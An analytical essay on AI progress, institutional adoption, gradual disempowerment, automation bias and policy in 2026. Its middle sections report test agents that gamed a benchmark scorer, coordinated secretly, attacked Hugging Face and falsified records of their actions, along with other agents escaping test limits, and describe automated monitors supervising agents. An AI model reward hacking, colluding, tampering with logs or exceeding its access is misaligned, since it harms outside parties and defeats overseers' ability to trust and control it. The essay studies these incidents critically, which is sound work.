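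The 9 per cent average is less safely below the threshold than it appears. If the whole gain had come during the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17 per cent, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent if research effort still only tripled. On the other hand, if Claude had only doubled the staff's productivity, the average would be 4 per cent a point, below either threshold. The calculation is reasonable evidence against self-sustaining acceleration so far, but it is little help in predicting how soon that could change.

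The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) implies that the speed of progress alone cannot show whether a system has become self-amplifying, because this can happen before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid for other reasons. It also implies that companies which share improvements could together form a self-amplifying system even if none would alone. This complicates Horowitz and Kahn's argument about leads, because the spread of ideas between companies makes it harder for one of them to stay ahead but could also help the whole field accelerate.

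The central loop does not require growth in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. The acceleration would probably be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking is somewhat similar, since an attempt to break into a system usually either works or fails. A model could therefore become much better at getting around digital restrictions while remaining mediocre at running a warehouse.

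The economy still matters indirectly, because researchers need chips and electricity. Better algorithms may be of little use without larger training runs, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Progress may also come in spurts if AI speeds up some parts of model training but not others. Slow adoption could limit what AI companies can spend, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that most of their money currently comes from investors betting on future profits. A company could therefore keep speeding up its AI development for some time despite slow adoption by customers, as long as investors kept funding it.

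Faster AI progress would make control harder by leaving less time to develop and test safeguards. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that ordinary improvements that fed back into research could quickly make one generation's precautions inadequate for the next, even without a sudden jump in capability.

Anthropic already relies heavily on automated systems to supervise its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of control outside the model, and Anthropic has put it in place without waiting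 for slow adoption. But the figures don't measure how many harmful actions the monitors missed, and some of the blocked decisions may have been harmless.

Anthropic also devoted about 6 per cent of its AI research computing to safety in a sample week in July, and the share was about 12 per cent for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes these figures as conservative, because the company classed work as capability research if it helped safety and capability equally.

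### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of automatically scored hacking tasks, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, although their recorded reasoning shows they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

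The incident began when agents whose tasks were impossible because of faults in the benchmark looked for other ways to get a passing score. In his summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to get it past a further check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

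Some agents also tried to falsify records of their actions. METR found that they succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Gradual testing depends on an accurate record of how a system behaved, so an owner who trusts altered records could give more authority to a system that should have failed its tests.

Hugging Face had not adopted these agents or given them any authority. The case therefore shows that a developer's AI can affect another organisation without going through the slow adoption process that Ding and Horowitz describe. It does not show a lasting loss of control. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR does not know why so many ended then. There is no sign that people tried and failed to stop the agents, and no need to assume that the agents would have resisted.

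METR's account has important gaps. Two of its staff and Greenblatt, who works for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would investigate. The inquiry excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they describe those agents as often unreliable. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, so the broad outline is well supported, but the exact counts could be somewhat wrong.

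Anthropic had the same problem, disclosing at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an OpenAI model had attacked targets outside its assignment in some test runs. Those runs were entirely simulated, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, so they are evidence of what the model might do and not of actual harm. Together with the Hugging Face attack, these two reports make it less likely that the problem came from one company's carelessness or one unusual benchmark. But all three cases involved hacking tests, in which developers ask a model to break into something, so they are weaker evidence about how agents behave when writing reports or checking invoices.

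### Whether these were ordinary security failures

An adoption theorist could reply that people have known for decades how to isolate dangerous software, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did it badly. This reply has a lot of merit. If the test environments had been properly closed off, the agents could not have reached anyone else's computers, whatever they were trying to do. If the tasks had worked, many of the agents would also have had no reason to cheat. Both remedies are familiar, and neither requires solving the problem of giving AI the right goals.

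But software under test does not usually recruit hundreds of other programs or tamper with the evidence its testers will rely on. Better isolation would protect outsiders but would not explain the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should find out whether particular training runs had rewarded such conduct and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. If the conduct came from training, it could reappear in internal deployment, where a company cannot isolate an agent completely because the agent needs access to do its job.

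The reply could also point to how little lasting harm the incidents seem to have done. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. If she means that the next failure will probably be a disaster, a single incident is not enough to support that claim. Still, the damage was small partly because of the agents' goal. Agents that need only a passing score have no use for long-term control of anything, so the fact that they didn't seek it is weak evidence about how agents with a more ambitious goal would behave.

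Adoption theorists have a stronger case when they say that large effects require resources and organisation. The agents ran on computers that OpenAI supplied, and their activity collapsed when their runs ended. To keep running elsewhere, they would have needed a steady supply of computing power whose owners did not notice the use or could not stop it. To affect a war or an economy, they would have needed much more, including equipment that people build and maintain. Nothing METR reports shows that they could have obtained these resources.

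The incident is less reassuring about how hard it is for AI agents to organise. The agents divided up their work within days. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others delegated parts of their tasks to other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the group. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Much of this effort was wasted on a check that did not exist, and agents pursuing the same score have less cause for conflict than officers competing for budgets. Even so, the organisational barrier that Horowitz observed in navies may be much lower for groups of AI agents.

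The argument about resources is also weaker inside the company, where an agent could do serious damage by misusing the access it already has, without needing an army or a factory. For instance, it might weaken the safety tests for its successor, which the company might then release to millions of customers. No one has shown that this has happened. The agent would still have to get past the company's monitors, so their reliability matters more than how quickly other firms adopt AI.

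Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that people will learn from small failures applies here too, if developers investigate them openly. OpenAI let METR examine the incident, and in September it said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, beginning with six. But OpenAI could redact confidential information from METR's report, and METR admits it knew its findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR also says a full inquiry could take weeks or months. If AI speeds up research, a company may replace the model and give its successor more to do before investigators can explain what went wrong.

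## Risks that arise because institutions adopt AI

No customer was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but people could also lose control of AI that governments and companies have bought, tested and found useful. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could slowly lose influence as institutions hand more of their work and decisions to AI, even if capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

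In this scenario, people as a whole could lose the ability to change the result even if no AI system has unintended goals and every system does what its owner asks. A company that replaces its staff with AI gets what it wanted, but if most companies do the same, they may produce a society that few people would have chosen.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's labour. A government that mistreats too many of its citizens may run short of taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for labour is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

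As institutions adopt AI, it starts to replace human labour. A firm can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing power and run it day and night, without the payroll taxes and safety rules that apply to employees. A firm that insists on having people check everything may lose business to one that does not. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer people able to do the work and increases the need for AI.

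An institution that needs people less has less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they barely tax them. If most tax came from AI companies, other governments might behave in the same way. Rulers also depend on soldiers, who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. An automated force would remove that risk for the ruler.

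Finally, the loss spreads from one institution to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This protects people from poverty but makes them depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their work. Companies can also use their profits to lobby against limits on AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which the widespread adoption of capable AI causes job losses that leave people unable to afford to live.

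The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people who become unnecessary will also become powerless. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found the oil. Retired people also keep their votes and pensions although employers no longer need them. But Norway still relies on its citizens to staff its offices and army, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves. These examples show that some people can keep their influence after they stop being useful, but not that people would keep it if hardly anyone's work mattered.

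*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters because if progress stopped when AI could do four fifths of the work in a country, the people doing the rest could still halt the country by going on strike.

### How far this matches Ding's theory

Ding expects a general-purpose technology to change a country through many uses, after a long delay, as institutions reorganise around it. Gradual disempowerment would work in much the same way. Automating one tax office would make little difference to citizens' influence, but automating thousands of offices, firms and army units might. The effect would also come late, because a firm can do without its accountants only after it has rearranged their work. If this reorganisation takes decades, as it did when factories electrified, most of the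 loss of influence could too.

Ding's account differs from that of Kulveit and colleagues in the role people play. In Ding's cases, countries pulled ahead because large numbers of mechanics and engineers learned to use the new technology, which made those people more valuable. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI is different because it may replace human thinking in nearly every role, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic. Ding's history supports their expectation of a broad and delayed effect, but it isn't evidence that AI will replace human thinking so widely.

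If AI could integrate itself into workplaces, it would remove the delay Ding describes and the bargaining power that engineers have while employers need them. People would then have less time to respond and less influence.

### Which armed forces would delegate first

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory can also suggest which armed forces would let AI make decisions first, based on their money and organisation. He does not use it this way, so the following predictions are inferences from the theory.

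Most armed forces could afford AI that ran on computers they already owned, though systems that depended on satellites or large sensor networks would favour rich ones. A force's organisation would matter more than its budget. The first to delegate decisions to AI would probably be forces that experiment a lot, define their task broadly or have rebuilt themselves after a defeat. New cyber and drone units should delegate sooner than old regiments because they have fewer senior officers who rose by making those decisions themselves.

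Within each force, commanders would find it easiest to delegate to AI the decisions that carry little status or that people make too slowly, such as those involved in sorting images, scheduling repairs and intercepting missiles. They would delegate the choice of targets later and the direction of a campaign last, if at all.

Officers who want to keep their authority would slow an army's adoption of AI. In Horowitz's theory, their resistance is a barrier to adoption. For Kulveit and colleagues, it is also part of what ties an army to the population, because an officer who still makes decisions can refuse an order. A ruler who fears a coup might therefore automate the army to get rid of such officers. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if the state could control them, would not build independent power bases. Horowitz's variables measure a state's capabilities and omit this motive,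 so a rigid army under a suspicious ruler might delegate decisions to AI sooner than his theory would predict.

Fear of a rival would weaken the resistance further. Horowitz has pointed out that governments cannot easily observe a rival's progress in software. Political leaders might therefore assume the worst and overrule reluctant officers, and some officers would probably give way because they expected the slower army to lose. This could happen even if the rival had no real lead. Kulveit and colleagues also list competition between states among the main pressures to adopt AI. They expect legal limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that held back could fall behind those that did not.

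Fear can speed up the delegation of military decisions to AI, but it can also slow it, because a commander may worry more about an AI that the enemy can deceive. Fear should speed up delegation most where a slow decision looks more dangerous than a wrong one, and missile defence is the clearest example. Nuclear launch is close to the opposite case, and Henry and Shattuck report that the Perry World House conference produced a recommendation to keep nuclear systems free of AI.

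Horowitz's own claims are narrower. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) suggest that the need for speed could lead officers to delegate authority to decision-support systems, even ones known to introduce errors. They give this as one reason to expect officers to trust AI too much, and then test whether future officers do. They do not say that competition will make armed forces lose control of their AI, and they conclude that good training can reduce the danger.

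### Whether supervisors catch mistakes

Most plans for delegating decisions to AI still have a person approve or overrule the machine. This works poorly if automation bias leads the person to trust the machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both errors with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the algorithm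 or analyst as either well tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

People changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. Their response to AI depended on how much they already knew about it. The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed an answer after advice from AI.

| Measure of background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
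|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The results fit that conclusion, but the table shows how often participants changed their minds, and some of those changes were correct. The task was also very hard for participants. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to consider a second opinion.

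The 2026 study measured errors more directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, they estimated 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

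The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. The cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easier trials (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the calculation uses 516, so it seems to include many trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to reject.

The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but it may not be due to military training. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. These errors may matter more in an institution where AI handles most cases and people see only the ones it flags.

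Other experiments found much heavier reliance on AI. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and optional access to a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people answered about 46 per cent of the problems correctly without help, 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and 31 per cent when it was wrong. In the first experiment, those who opened the chat followed wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. Faulty advice reduced accuracy even when participants earned money for correct answers. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the study used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

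Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the system look trustworthy by ensuring its first ten suggestions were correct.

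Studies of AI in ordinary practice can find weaker effects on people's decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which doctors' notes showed no detectable sign that AI-written assessments had changed the doctors' decisions. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the analysis did not test what they do when the AI is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the design of the system and whether people are accountable for mistakes. Institutions can therefore reduce it, though doing so takes some time.

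These experiments cover decisions that take seconds or minutes, whereas gradual disempowerment would take years. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the two by suggesting that teams of people and AI might produce work that reflects human values less well than people's own work does, but win business because they are more efficient. Important work could then drift away from what people want, even with a person on every team.

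### Whether institutions could change course

Adoption does not always increase, since institutions sometimes abandon automated advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and then gradually returned to their earlier practice. But the tool only advised these judges, who had kept both the authority and the skill to decide cases themselves.

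Institutions find it harder to stop using AI once their staff have lost the skill to do the work themselves. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* describes loss of skill as a long-term risk of relying on AI, because doctors get less practice in diagnosis. Most of the doctors interviewed, however, did not fear losing their autonomy. Suppose a tax office hands all its assessments to AI, and each year 15 per cent of the staff who can do them by hand leave. About half remain after four years (0.85⁴ = 0.52), and only a fifth after ten. If the office needs half of them to resume the work, it can recover from a fault that appears in year three, but by year eight it must train new people first and may have too few experienced staff left to teach them.

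Armed forces may already find it hard to stop using AI. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Army may not have dismissed the other 1,980, but a force that had planned around 20 would struggle to find 2,000 trained people in the middle of a war. Switching off the AI would then mean finding far fewer targets, which a commander might accept in peacetime but refuse under attack.

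Another objection is that competition rewards reliable AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it did with self-driving cars. This is a good reason to expect fewer accidents, but it does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which reliable systems make more likely. A bank can serve its customers perfectly with AI and no longer need any employees. Reliability also makes supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

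Slow adoption should also let late adopters learn from early ones, but mainly about harms that appear early and can be traced to the AI, such as wrong bills or unfair criminal sentences. The harms of gradual disempowerment may appear late. In an illustrative model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a time as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has automated all work. People who judged AI by their pay would think it was succeeding until shortly before the collapse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not notice small reductions in human control until they had already given up their authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. Such measures would help, but nobody yet knows what level of either would be dangerous.

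### Safeguard or delay

Slow diffusion is a safeguard when harm shows up while people still have the skill, authority and a good reason to take the work back. In the tax office, moving a tenth of the assessments to AI each year would keep staff in practice for most of a decade, and other offices could lend experienced people. If the harm appears only after nearly every office has finished, slower adoption mostly just postpones it. The delay still helps, because more people live under institutions they can influence and researchers have longer to look for a remedy, though Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

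Slow diffusion is likely to give some institutions time to correct their mistakes while leaving others at risk. Courts and hospitals have a reasonable chance of correcting themselves, because they face little pressure from foreign rivals and their mistakes harm people who can complain. Armed forces have a worse chance, because they work in secret and fear being slower than an enemy. An army that took thirty years to adopt AI throughout could, within the first five, lose the ability to choose targets without it.

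## Choosing policy when both accounts may be right

Governments have to train officials, equip armed forces and supervise AI companies before they know whether AGI is close. Both accounts may be right, so governments cannot choose a policy just by picking the more likely one. Most institutions could take decades to absorb AI, as Horowitz and Kahn expect, while a few companies soon build systems that can do their own research, as Aschenbrenner expects.

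In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman sort the possible futures. Their first scale runs from superintelligence that can improve itself to "bounded and jagged" AI, which hits limits, at least for a while, and is far better at some tasks than others. If AI becomes superintelligent, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify enormous spending on the most advanced models. If it is bounded and jagged, a government would do better to spread AI through the economy. Another scale is how easily followers can catch up.

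In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their Foreign Affairs essay *The Real AI Race*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China. The first four are to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which usually means that rivals lower their standards to keep up with one another. A country could win the first race and lose the second if, for instance, its companies built the best models but its army could not use them.

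### Four cases

The speed of uptake is a separate question because it affects both how people might lose control of AI and which country benefits. In the table, "soon" means that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job within about five years. Uptake is slow if most firms, public bodies and armed forces need decades to reorganise around AI. In all four cases, AI companies adopt their own systems quickly.

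| | Uptake is slow | Uptake is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Very capable systems arrive soon** | A few developers and agencies have powerful AI while hospitals and water companies still run old software. A government should watch the developers closely and help everyone else defend themselves. | Institutions hand over work before anyone understands the systems well. A government should limit what AI may do alone and keep enough trained people to take the work back. |
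| **Very capable systems arrive later** | Countries compete for decades over skills and reorganisation. A government should invest in training, data and computing, and learn from early failures. | Familiar kinds of AI spread through the economy within a few years. A government should deal with job losses and dependence on AI, and has little need to push adoption. |

The evidence on ordinary firms is consistent with slow adoption so far, but it is little help in predicting when very capable systems will arrive. A country may also be in two cases at once, if its courts adopt AI slowly and its cyber command adopts it quickly. It may move from one case to another, because a sufficiently capable system could do much of the work of integrating itself into an organisation.

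Six common proposals fare differently across the four cases.

| Policy | Soon, slow uptake | Soon, fast uptake | Later, slow uptake | Later, fast uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training officials to use AI | Helps them question developers' claims | Helps them notice errors | Speeds up useful adoption | Helps them notice errors |
| Subsidised computing | Helps if it pays for safety and defence, harms if it speeds up the race | Same | Helps more people use AI | Adds little |
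| Export controls on chips | May buy time, may also provoke a rival | Same | Cost sales and encourage rival chipmakers | Same |
| Security at AI companies | Makes it harder to steal a dangerous system | Same | Protects trade secrets | Same |
| Testing before internal use | May catch dangerous behaviour before a system has access | Same | Small benefit, some delay | Finds faults before they spread |
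| Deadlines for military adoption | May put untested systems into service | Adds to pressure that is already too strong | Overcomes resistance | Mostly unnecessary |

Security, testing and training help in every case. Security and testing are worth most if very capable systems arrive soon, but they are a fairly inexpensive precaution even if not. In the collection by Mitre and colleagues, the AI policy specialist Miles Brundage cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out the most sophisticated state hackers. However, a company that guards its secrets also tells outsiders less about its risks, as METR found at Anthropic.

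Training for officials who supervise AI has to be good enough to keep them from deferring to it too much. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a little background in AI deferred to it more often than people with none, so a one-day course might make officials worse supervisors.

The effect of subsidising computing depends on who gets it. Horowitz and Kahn want it for university researchers, who could use it to test models or build defensive software as well as to find new applications. Subsidising a company's largest training run would do more to speed the arrival of very capable systems.

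#### Export controls

Export controls are the policy most closely tied to the AGI-centred account. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. Policy then centred on chips as the way to slow China down.

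Graylin thinks the controls have backfired. He puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from between 12 and 14, and says it narrowed as the controls tightened. But 80,000 Hours put the gap at about six and a half months, and a shrinking gap does not show that the controls failed, since it might have shrunk faster without them. His better argument is that America would have less to bargain with if China had its own chips. He would keep controls aimed at military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and he accepts that broader ones might gain some time in a war.

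Brundage would make access to the best chips conditional on verified safety standards. This could help in the two "soon" cases, but only while other countries still want American chips.

#### Military deadlines

The case for deadlines is strongest where Horowitz's theory applies, in forces whose senior officers resist change. Graylin says that certifying a model for secret American military work can take more than 12 months. If the American lead is six months, a rival may have an equally good model before the American armed forces can use theirs. Someone who shares Graylin's view will want faster certification, but a commander who thinks a lead is decisive may want to skip certification, which is more dangerous.

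A hypothetical scoring shows why the form of a deadline matters. Suppose a fixed deadline gains 3 points if very capable systems arrive later, because it overcomes resistance, and loses 9 if they arrive soon, because units receive weapons that nobody has tested properly. A deadline that lapses whenever a system fails its tests gains 2 points in the first case and loses 1 in the second. If p is the chance of the systems arriving soon, the fixed deadline has an expected value of 3 − 12p and the conditional one 2 − 3p. The conditional deadline is better whenever p is above about 11 per cent, so a government with these scores could prefer it even if it thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. At 30 per cent, the conditional deadline has an expected value of 1.1 points and the fixed one −0.6.

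### Whether a faster race would be safer

The collection by Mitre and colleagues came out in September 2025, the same month that Horowitz, one of its editors, published his attack on the "AGI delusion". The two are compatible, because someone who expects AGI to be distant can still want to know what a race to build it would do, just as armed forces plan for wars they consider unlikely. The collection's contributors disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Brundage expects a computer-based form of AGI by the end of 2027, while Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

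Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments know something powerful may be coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten another that cannot tell whether they are defensive. Progress in AI is harder to measure than a missile arsenal because it is mostly hidden in code and data. Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

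A faster race would shorten this period. Kreps thinks the period could make the world safer if governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, the size of data centres and similar signs. She also hopes AGI would forecast how a rival might interpret a blockade or economic sanctions, so leaders would make fewer mistakes.

Most of the benefit in this argument comes from openness, and speed can reduce that benefit. Suppose a government's information about a rival is always six months old. If AI's abilities double every seven months, the rival is about 1.8 times as capable as the government thinks (2^(6/7)). If they double every three and a half months, it is about 3.3 times as capable. Faster progress would shorten the uncertain period, but the mistakes made during it could be larger. The arrival of AGI would not end the uncertainty if superintelligence might follow.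 Kreps also accepts that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not.

The current uncertainty about China illustrates her concern. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat, but says Chinese technologists have reasons to keep quiet about AGI even if they believe in it. ChinaTalk, by contrast, found that China's latest Five-Year Plan lists AGI as a separate track. An American official could read Chinese silence about AGI as either lack of interest or concealment.

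Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because developers under pressure cut corners. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax safeguards if competitors did. Outside experts were getting days or weeks to test new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage argues that if companies had simply become quicker at testing, they would have fixed more of the known faults before release. He cites a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it.

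A couple of examples cannot show how common corner-cutting is. The 2026 failures to isolate AI agents are the kind of lapse Brundage warned about, but nobody has established that haste caused them. He also has a good answer to Kreps's Cold War argument. The superpowers took years to develop the ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other that made them less likely to stumble into war, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. He expects the situation with AI to change within weeks or months.

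Kreps makes a good case for sharing information, and Brundage's argument about speed is stronger still. Governments can act on both arguments, since they can publish test results and notify one another of accidents without training models any faster.

### A visible line between military and civilian AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, doubt that governments can limit AI itself. In their chapter for Mitre and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are closely mixed. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, but one checking whether an AI model has military uses might need to see the model, its training data and the plans for using it, which would expose both commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

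Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping military uses of AI recognisable, and their precedent is the rocket. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that military AI could carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware and networks, and explain its decisions in a form people can check.

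They describe an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set these standards and require them of anyone who wanted its military technology. They think companies would join for ordinary business reasons. American chemical firms supported the treaty banning chemical weapons partly because they could have lost $600 million a year if they were excluded from regulated markets. Governments are also large customers for AI.

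A state could cheat by leaving the mark off a military system, which would then look civilian. Vaynman and Volpe propose audits, but these bring back some of the intrusion the scheme was meant to avoid. They also say that the scheme works only if no state can gain a massive advantage by being first to AGI and if secret leads do not last long. Horowitz and Kahn make the same assumptions, so the proposal would be least dependable if Aschenbrenner were right.

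Ding and Dafoe's history also suggests that separate military chips and networks could become as expensive to maintain as the US Army's separate electrical system did, and could cut armed forces off from civilian improvements. A marked system could still behave in ways nobody intended. The requirement to explain decisions would help with that if the explanations were accurate, and it might be worth having even without a cartel.

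### Policy by the end of 2026

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In September, after another agent got around limits on internet access, the company announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Both pauses fit the control half of the AGI-centred account, because they responded to dangers that arose inside a developer before customers had adopted anything. They also count somewhat against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible. If every American developer had paused for two weeks and no Chinese developer had, the American lead of six and a half months would have shrunk by about 7 per cent.

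In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei takes both halves of the AGI-centred account seriously, since he wants time for safety and a lead for democracies. The adoption theories offer little guidance on how fast to train a model, but they suggest that a country could slow down at the frontier and still keep gaining from the AI it already has.

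#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of control:

1. Companies monitor their models during training and use, including for attempts to get into computer systems in unintended ways.
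2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. Outside auditors check it independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The White House announced deadlines after a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

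The accord's name is a poor guide to its purpose. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term now covers an ordinary chatbot. Another order that day put a chatbot on a government website to help people find public services, which is an adoption policy. The accord is closer to the AGI-centred account because it deals with what models might do during training, though none of its controls depends on believing in AGI.

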